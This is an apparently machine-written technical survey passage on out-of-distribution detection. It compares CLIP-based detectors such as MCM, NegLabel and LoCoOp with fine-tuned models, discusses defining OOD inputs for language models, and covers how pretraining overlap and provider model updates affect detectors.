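Operators often care more about wrong predictions than about where an input came from, and this is the best reply to Li and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues had argued this three years earlier. They held that a detector should reject an ID image that the model misclassifies and accept a shifted image that the model classifies correctly. By that standard, uncertainty about the label is useful even when the input is ID.

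Which scores look good depends on which images count as ID. With a ResNet-50, Zhu and colleagues found that the FPR95 of softmax confidence was 27.5 points worse than GradNorm's when all ImageNet validation images counted as ID, but 16.6 points better when only the correctly classified images counted.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* found the same pattern. Softmax confidence had an AUROC of 90.7% when separating OOD images from correctly classified ID images, but 67.7% when separating them from misclassified ones. GRAM reached 89.7% in both cases, but it was no better than chance at telling the model's correct predictions from its mistakes. Softmax confidence is therefore more useful for sending likely errors to a reviewer, and GRAM is more useful for finding new classes.

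This reply doesn't justify relying on confidence scores when the model is confidently wrong. Labelling the airplane as a dog is an error by either standard, and softmax confidence doesn't flag it. Li and colleagues are right that scoring well on a benchmark doesn't make a classifier a general detector of unfamiliar inputs.

They go too far if they conclude that such methods aren't worth using. They also argue that Outlier Exposure and adding a class for unknown inputs don't fix the basic problem, but an extra class worked almost perfectly in Shah's experiment with apple leaves. A method with no general guarantee can still work very well on a narrow task, so an operator has to test it on that task.

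### A short transfer test

To test whether a detector carries over to other models, an operator can start with two architectures, such as a ResNet and a vision transformer, and three training recipes for each. One recipe should be plain, one should use mixup and label smoothing, and one should use strong image augmentation without changing the labels. All six models need the same in-distribution classes. Most of the training can be avoided if public weights exist for most of the models, though their pre-training data can differ.

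The tester should then run each model on four kinds of input: new classes that resemble the known ones, plainly unrelated inputs, known classes under changed conditions, and simple faults such as blank or noisy images. The operator should decide beforehand whether to accept or reject known classes under changed conditions. The tester should also check the OOD sets for classes that appear in the training data. For graphs, the test should include changes to features and links as well as new classes.

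The operator should run the detector in three ways:

1. Copy all its settings from the first model, but set a new threshold with ID data.
2. Recompute any averages, covariances or stored features for each model as well.
3. Repeat all the tuning or training that the method allows, with the same compute limit for every method.

If a method can't run in the first way because the new features have a different size, that failure is also a useful result. Comparing the three runs shows how much work each new model will require. A trained detector may do well in the third run even if it can't be reused in the first.

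With six models and four kinds of input, each run gives 24 results. For inputs the detector should reject, the operator should record AUROC and the share accepted at the chosen threshold. For changed inputs it should accept, the operator should record the share it wrongly flags. The worst result matters as well as the average, as does the number of cases where the detector does worse than plain softmax confidence.

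Suppose one detector averages 88% AUROC but falls to 55% on models trained with mixup, while another averages 85% and never falls below 78%. The first is a reasonable choice for a plain ResNet that will stay in service for years. The second is safer for a team that expects to change its model, but the team should still repeat the four tests on each new version before relying on it.

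## Detection for large pretrained models

Many teams now start from a general model that another organisation trained on hundreds of millions of images or on a large part of the web. Retraining such a model may take more compute than the team has, and it is impossible if the provider keeps the weights private, so the team may be unable to use detection methods that require retraining. However, some of these models can compare an image with a text description, so a list of class names may be enough to build a detector.

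### Matching images to class names

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images, so that an image and its caption produce vectors, called embeddings, that point in similar directions. To classify an image, a user embeds a phrase such as "this is a photo of a barn" for each class and picks the phrase with the highest cosine similarity to the image. Researchers call this "zero-shot" because it uses no training images from the task.

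Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turn the similarities $s_k$ into a score called maximum concept matching (MCM). With the sign reversed so that higher means more likely OOD, it is

$$S(x) = 1 - \max_k \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

This score is softmax confidence with class names in place of a trained final layer. The similarities lie in a narrow range, so the exponentials are almost linear at the usual temperature of $\tau = 1$. As with ODIN's large temperatures, the score ranks images by roughly the gap between the top similarity and the average one.

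Suppose an ID image has similarities of 0.26, 0.10 and 0.10 to three class names, and an OOD image has 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24. Their top similarities are the same, but their MCM scores are 0.630 for the ID image and 0.662 for the OOD image. On ImageNet-1K, detection using the top similarity alone had an average FPR95 of 69.1%, and MCM reduced this to 42.7%.

MCM scores an image using only the embeddings of the image and the class names, without gradients. It needs ID images only to set the threshold. The operator can change the task by changing the list of class names. With car models as the ID classes and wildlife, scenes and textures as OOD data, the average FPR95 was 0.08%, but this is an easy test because cars look very different from the OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, the average AUROC was 90.8% with a base-size CLIP model and 91.5% with a larger one.

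Ming and colleagues describe the 91.5% as better than methods that require training, but in their own results one such method scored higher. They trained a new final layer on the larger model's frozen features, and energy computed from that layer reached 93.5%, while softmax confidence reached 85.7%. An operator with labelled images and access to embeddings may therefore beat MCM by fitting a single layer.

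### Negative labels

MCM compares an image only with the ID classes. If these are all breeds of dog, a photograph of a wolf may match one breed much better than the others and so be mistaken for ID. Adding "wolf" to the list would help, but the operator rarely knows which OOD classes will appear.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add thousands of words instead. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large lexical database, and measures how far the embedding of each word is from those of the ID class names. It keeps the 10,000 most distant words as negative labels. With the sign reversed, the score is the negative labels' share of the total:

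$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{j \in \mathrm{neg}} e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in \mathrm{ID}} e^{s_k/\tau} + \sum_{j \in \mathrm{neg}} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau = 0.01$, so small differences in similarity change the score a lot. With one ID name and one negative label, an image with similarity 0.30 to the ID name and 0.25 to the negative label scores 0.007, while an image with similarities of 0.22 and 0.25 scores 0.95. NegLabel computes the score separately for 100 groups of negative labels and averages the results, which limits the harm when a negative label matches an ID image.

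Choosing the labels takes a few minutes on one GPU, and scoring takes about a millisecond per image. The method requires the same access as MCM, plus a word list.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified model in which each negative label independently matches an ID image with probability $p_1$ and an OOD image with a higher probability $p_2$. If $p_1$ is 1% and $p_2$ is 2%, then 100 labels average one match for an ID image and two for an OOD image, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4, so the counts overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200 and the standard deviations are 10 and 14, so the counts hardly overlap. But real labels aren't independent, and the supply of suitable words is limited. AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose from 91.6% with 1,000 labels to 94.2% with 10,000, then fell to 92.7% with 50,000.

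NegLabel's performance also depends on its word list. In *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it with a list of common words instead of WordNet. Its AUROC on photographs of plants and animals fell from 99.5% to 86.9%, probably because WordNet includes many more names of species. The average over four OOD datasets fell from 94.2% to 89.3%, below MCM's 90.8%. NegLabel needs no OOD images, but it evidently works best when the word list covers the kinds of things that will appear in its inputs. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* that researchers often call classes "unknown" because a method has no images of them, even when it uses text about them.

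A negative label can be related in meaning to an ID class even when their embeddings are far apart. *NegRefine* (2025) points out that a negative label can be a subcategory of an ID class, which makes the detector flag ID images as OOD. Peng and colleagues address this by treating the word list as a mixture of related and unrelated words, then subtracting an estimate of what the related words contribute. This lowered average FPR95 from 25.4% to 22.4%.

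Negative labels also help when the ID images change style. With sketches as the ID data, MCM's AUROC fell to 82.3%, while NegLabel's was 93.6%. A sketch of a husky may match "husky" and "malamute" equally well, which lowers MCM's top probability. NegLabel adds up the matches with all ID names, so confusion between two known breeds has little effect on its score.

### Tuning the prompt with ID examples

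An operator with some labelled images can also tune the text around each class name, much as graph prompting adapts graphs to a fixed encoder. CoOp, a common classification method, replaces words such as "a photo of a" with 16 learned vectors and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. These vectors can pick up irrelevant details. If every training photograph of a boat shows water, the learned embedding for "boat" may also match water, and the detector would then treat an empty lake as in-distribution.

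Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) designed *LoCoOp* to prevent this. It divides each training image into a 14 by 14 grid and finds the regions where the true class isn't among CLIP's top 200 guesses out of 1,000. These regions, mostly background, serve as auxiliary outliers. The loss for such a region $j$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoOp}} - \lambda H(p_j)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoOp}}$ is the classification loss on the whole image, $H(p_j)$ is the entropy of the class probabilities for the region, and $\lambda$ is 0.25. Minimising the loss makes the predictions for the background more even, much like Outlier Exposure but without collecting outliers or changing the model's weights. It does require gradients through the text encoder, so a service that returns only embeddings isn't enough.

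At test time, the best results came from a version of MCM that also uses the strongest match between a class name and any single region of the image. Its AUROC on ImageNet-1K was 90.8% without tuning, 92.1% after tuning on one image per class and 93.5% after tuning on 16. Although this tuning is called "few-shot", it used 1,000 labelled images in the first case and 16,000 in the second. On plants and animals, tuning on one image per class lowered AUROC from 96.7% to 94.9%.

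The table gives averages from Peng and colleagues' 2026 comparison, which uses the base-size CLIP model and ImageNet-1K. NegPrompt uses in-distribution data to learn prompts that represent what each class is not.

| Method | Requirements beyond image and text embeddings | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | Class names | 90.8% | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | Class names and a word list | 94.2% | 25.4% |
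| NegLabel with Peng and colleagues' correction | Class names and a word list | 94.5% | 22.4% |
| LoCoOp | Class names, 16 labelled images per class, region features and gradients | 93.5% | 28.7% |
| NegPrompt | Class names, ID training data and gradients | 94.8% | 23.0% |
| Energy after fine-tuning CLIP | ID training data and permission to fine-tune | 91.5% | 39.9% |

The best training-free method scores within half a point of the best tuned one, so negative labels are the obvious first choice when the classes have clear names. Prompt tuning is worth trying if negative labels fail on the operator's own data.

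### Where fine-tuning still wins

Most OOD images in that comparison look very different from the ID classes. Cappio Borlino, Lu and Tommasi (2024) built a harder benchmark in *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning*. They split the classes of each dataset in half, so that a detector with examples of 98 car models has to reject 98 others. The other datasets contain textures, aerial photographs, scenes and common objects. In a second set of tests, the ID examples and the test images also differ in style. For example, all the test images may be clip art while none of the ID examples are.

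The comparison was between pretrained networks in their original state and networks fine-tuned on the ID examples. The strongest image-only network was DINOv2, which was trained without labels on 142 million images. The table gives average AUROC. In the first three rows, the detection score is the distance to the nearest ID example.

| Detector | Same style | New style |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, no fine-tuning | 79.8% | 71.3% |
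| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 88.6% | 74.8% |
| DINOv2, average of original and fine-tuned weights | 89.1% | 78.6% |
| CLIP with MCM | Below 79.8% | 81.7% |

Fine-tuning gained almost nine points when the style stayed the same. MCM performed poorly on textures, aerial patterns and car models, whose names are a poor guide to their appearance. Using distances between CLIP's image embeddings worked much better than using its class names in these tests.

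Class names became an advantage when the style changed, because they don't depend on the style of any example. Fine-tuning still raised DINOv2's AUROC, but it also raised FPR95 from 80.8% to 83.2%, so an operator with a strict threshold would be worse off. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights gave a better AUROC than either set alone. This helped the networks with large-scale pretraining but considerably harmed the smaller ones.

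Fine-tuning DINOv2 wasn't worthwhile on the usual ImageNet-1K tests. Distances to class averages in the original network gave an AUROC of 92.5% and an FPR95 of 31.6%. The best figures after fine-tuning were 90.4% and 41.6%, each from a different score. Fine-tuning also raises the fitting term in the earlier cost formula, because it took 48 training runs for each row of the main results, while the original networks needed none.

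Fine-tuning is therefore most justified when the OOD classes are closely related to the ID classes and future inputs will look like the training examples. It also requires access to the weights. Many operators could fine-tune the DINOv2 network, which has about 300 million parameters, but someone who buys predictions from a provider usually can't.

### What counts as OOD for a language model

*AP-OOD* (2026), which presents a detector for language models, gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. If the model was trained only on news, the recipe is clearly outside its training data. A general language model was almost certainly trained on many recipes, but its operator usually can't check this because many developers don't disclose their pretraining data.

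Even if a model's training data were fully disclosed, it could still be unclear whether a request is out of distribution. Almost any ordinary request resembles something in a collection of trillions of words, but it may combine familiar elements in a new way. For example, tax law and Welsh may both be common in the data while questions about tax law in Welsh are rare. Whether such a question counts as out of distribution depends on how finely one divides the data.

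An operator can avoid this problem by defining ID by the deployment's task. Ming and colleagues do this for images by defining ID as the classes named in the current task, rather than everything in CLIP's pretraining data. For the summariser, ID might mean English-language news articles of up to 3,000 words. A recipe would then be OOD even if the model could summarise it perfectly. The operator also has to decide whether borderline cases, such as press releases and opinion columns, count as ID, and collect examples to fit the detector and set its threshold.

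This keeps the system within its intended use, but finding wrong answers is a separate task, since a model can also make mistakes on an ordinary news article.

### Hidden states, token probabilities and text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. With access to token probabilities, an operator can compute how unpredictable a text of $T$ tokens is:

$$S = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

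This score can fail badly when the task defines what counts as ID. Suppose every token in a recipe has a probability of 0.5, and every token in a news report full of unfamiliar names has a probability of 0.2. The recipe scores 0.69 and the news report scores 1.61, so the news report looks more OOD even if the task is about news. The score measures how predictable the text is for the model, and many texts irrelevant to the task may be highly predictable for a general model.

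A detector can compare a text's hidden states, the internal vectors that the model computes for each token, with those of examples from the task. A simple version averages the vectors in each text and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the average for ID texts. But averaging can hide differences, because two tokens with values of 1 and −1 have the same average as two tokens with values of 0. *AP-OOD* uses attention pooling, which can give some tokens more weight than others, and reports better OOD detection in summarisation and translation. Both methods require access to the model's hidden states.

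In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat next-token prediction as classification, with the vocabulary as the classes. This lets them adapt existing OOD scores to detect hallucinations, or false statements, in reasoning tasks. Their detectors need no training and only one generated answer. The comparison with image classification is imperfect because "large" and "big" may both be good next words, so a model that splits its probability between them isn't necessarily making a mistake.

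Hidden states may add little when a detector already makes good use of the model's outputs. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) combined the available output information into a strong baseline, then compared it with and without hidden states on the same data. Adding hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.4 percentage points on open-ended questions and 3.9 points on multiple-choice questions. Earlier studies had often tested hidden states alone or against weaker baselines, which made hidden states look more useful. The experiment tested only the detection of wrong answers, so hidden states might still help more with detecting requests outside a task.

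Someone with access only to text can run their own small encoder to embed each request and measure its distance from ID examples. Like GOOD-D, this detector never uses the working model, so it works with any provider. It can flag a recipe sent to a news summariser, but it can't predict how the provider's model will handle the recipe.

### How pretraining limits detection

The operator doesn't do the pretraining, but the pretraining data still affects what a detector can find. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on different collections. At the same ID accuracy, models trained on OpenAI's own collection detected OOD images better than models trained on LAION, and the source of the data mattered more than its quantity. Müller and Hein (2024) also found, in *How to Train Your ViT for OOD Detection*, that the type of pretraining strongly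 affects which detection method works well.

MCM can perform worse than chance on medical images. *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) tested it with two CLIP-like models trained on medical data. On microscope images of tissue from unfamiliar sources, its AUROC was 47.3% with UniMedCLIP and 40.1% with BioMedCLIP. A Mahalanobis distance fitted to the image features of 1,815 unlabelled ID images reached 80.5% and 73.0%, respectively.

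CLASP compares features from several layers with each text prompt and adds the similarities to the image features before measuring the distance. This raised the result with UniMedCLIP to 87.5%. CLASP is called "zero-shot" because it needs no labels or fine-tuning, but it still uses the ID images. On chest X-rays with findings absent from the ID data, no method exceeded 66.4%. CLASP separated healthy brain scans from scans with tumours almost perfectly, but the two groups came from different collections, so differences in how the scans were made may explain part of that result.

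High scores on natural images may also depend on the model's pretraining data. A benchmark's "unseen" classes are absent from the task's ID classes, but CLIP may have been trained on thousands of captioned pictures of them. This overlap is acceptable if the operator wants to reject familiar objects that don't belong to the task, but it makes a high score weaker evidence that CLIP would flag something new, such as a device invented after its training. Cappio Borlino and colleagues reduced one source of overlap by choosing common-object classes that differ from ImageNet's, but nobody outside OpenAI can check CLIP's private data for overlap.

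*OpenPatch* (2023) tested the effect of overlap directly, on 3D objects. The researchers repeated the pretraining after removing every class related to the ID examples or the test data, and performance fell slightly. They attribute most of the drop to the smaller training set. This is reassuring, but the experiment used a different kind of data from CLIP's and a far smaller model, and it removed classes related to the ID data as well as the OOD data.

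Fine-tuning on outliers can also be harmful when they overlap with the pretraining data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* reports fine-tuning CLIP with Outlier Exposure, using YFCC15M images as the outliers. CLIP's pretraining had included the same images. The paper suggests that pushing them away from the ID classes damaged the embeddings CLIP had already learned. An operator who fine-tunes a pretrained model on outliers should therefore compare the fine-tuned model with the original.

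Overlap can also make a detector look worse, as it did in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, where the mislabelled class was among the ID examples used to fit the detectors. Including a class in those examples teaches the detector to accept it, whereas seeing the class in pretraining can help a model recognise that it lies outside the task.

### When the provider updates the model

When a provider updates a model, a detector fitted to the old embeddings can stop working, even if the operator changes nothing. Suppose the operator has stored a class average at (1, 0), and the update rotates every image embedding by 90 degrees. An ordinary image of that class now lands near (0, 1), about 1.4 from the stored average, so the detector flags it. The new model may be just as good as the old one. If the text embeddings have rotated too, the similarity between each image and each name is unchanged. The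 operator then only has to re-embed the labels to use MCM or NegLabel, but has to recompute the features of all the ID examples to use a distance score.

Real updates change more than the orientation of the embeddings, and no published study appears to have measured their effect on fitted detectors. Comparisons between models show that refitting a detector after an update may not restore its earlier performance. CLASP's AUROC on the tissue images was 87.5% with UniMedCLIP but only 70.6% with BioMedCLIP, even though Islam and colleagues fitted it separately to each. On ImageNet-1K, NegLabel's AUROC ranged from 90.8% to 94.6% across eight vision-language models with the same settings.

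If possible, the operator should specify a fixed version of the model and ask how long the provider will support it. They should also keep the original ID examples, because a new model's features can't be computed from stored features alone. To detect changes in the service, the operator can send it the same 200 inputs every day and compare the embeddings or detector scores with saved values. If the differences exceed normal variation, the operator should refit the detector, set a new threshold and test it on OOD examples again. A detector that runs on the operator's own encoder doesn't need refitting when the provider updates its model, but the operator should still check that the new model handles the intended task.
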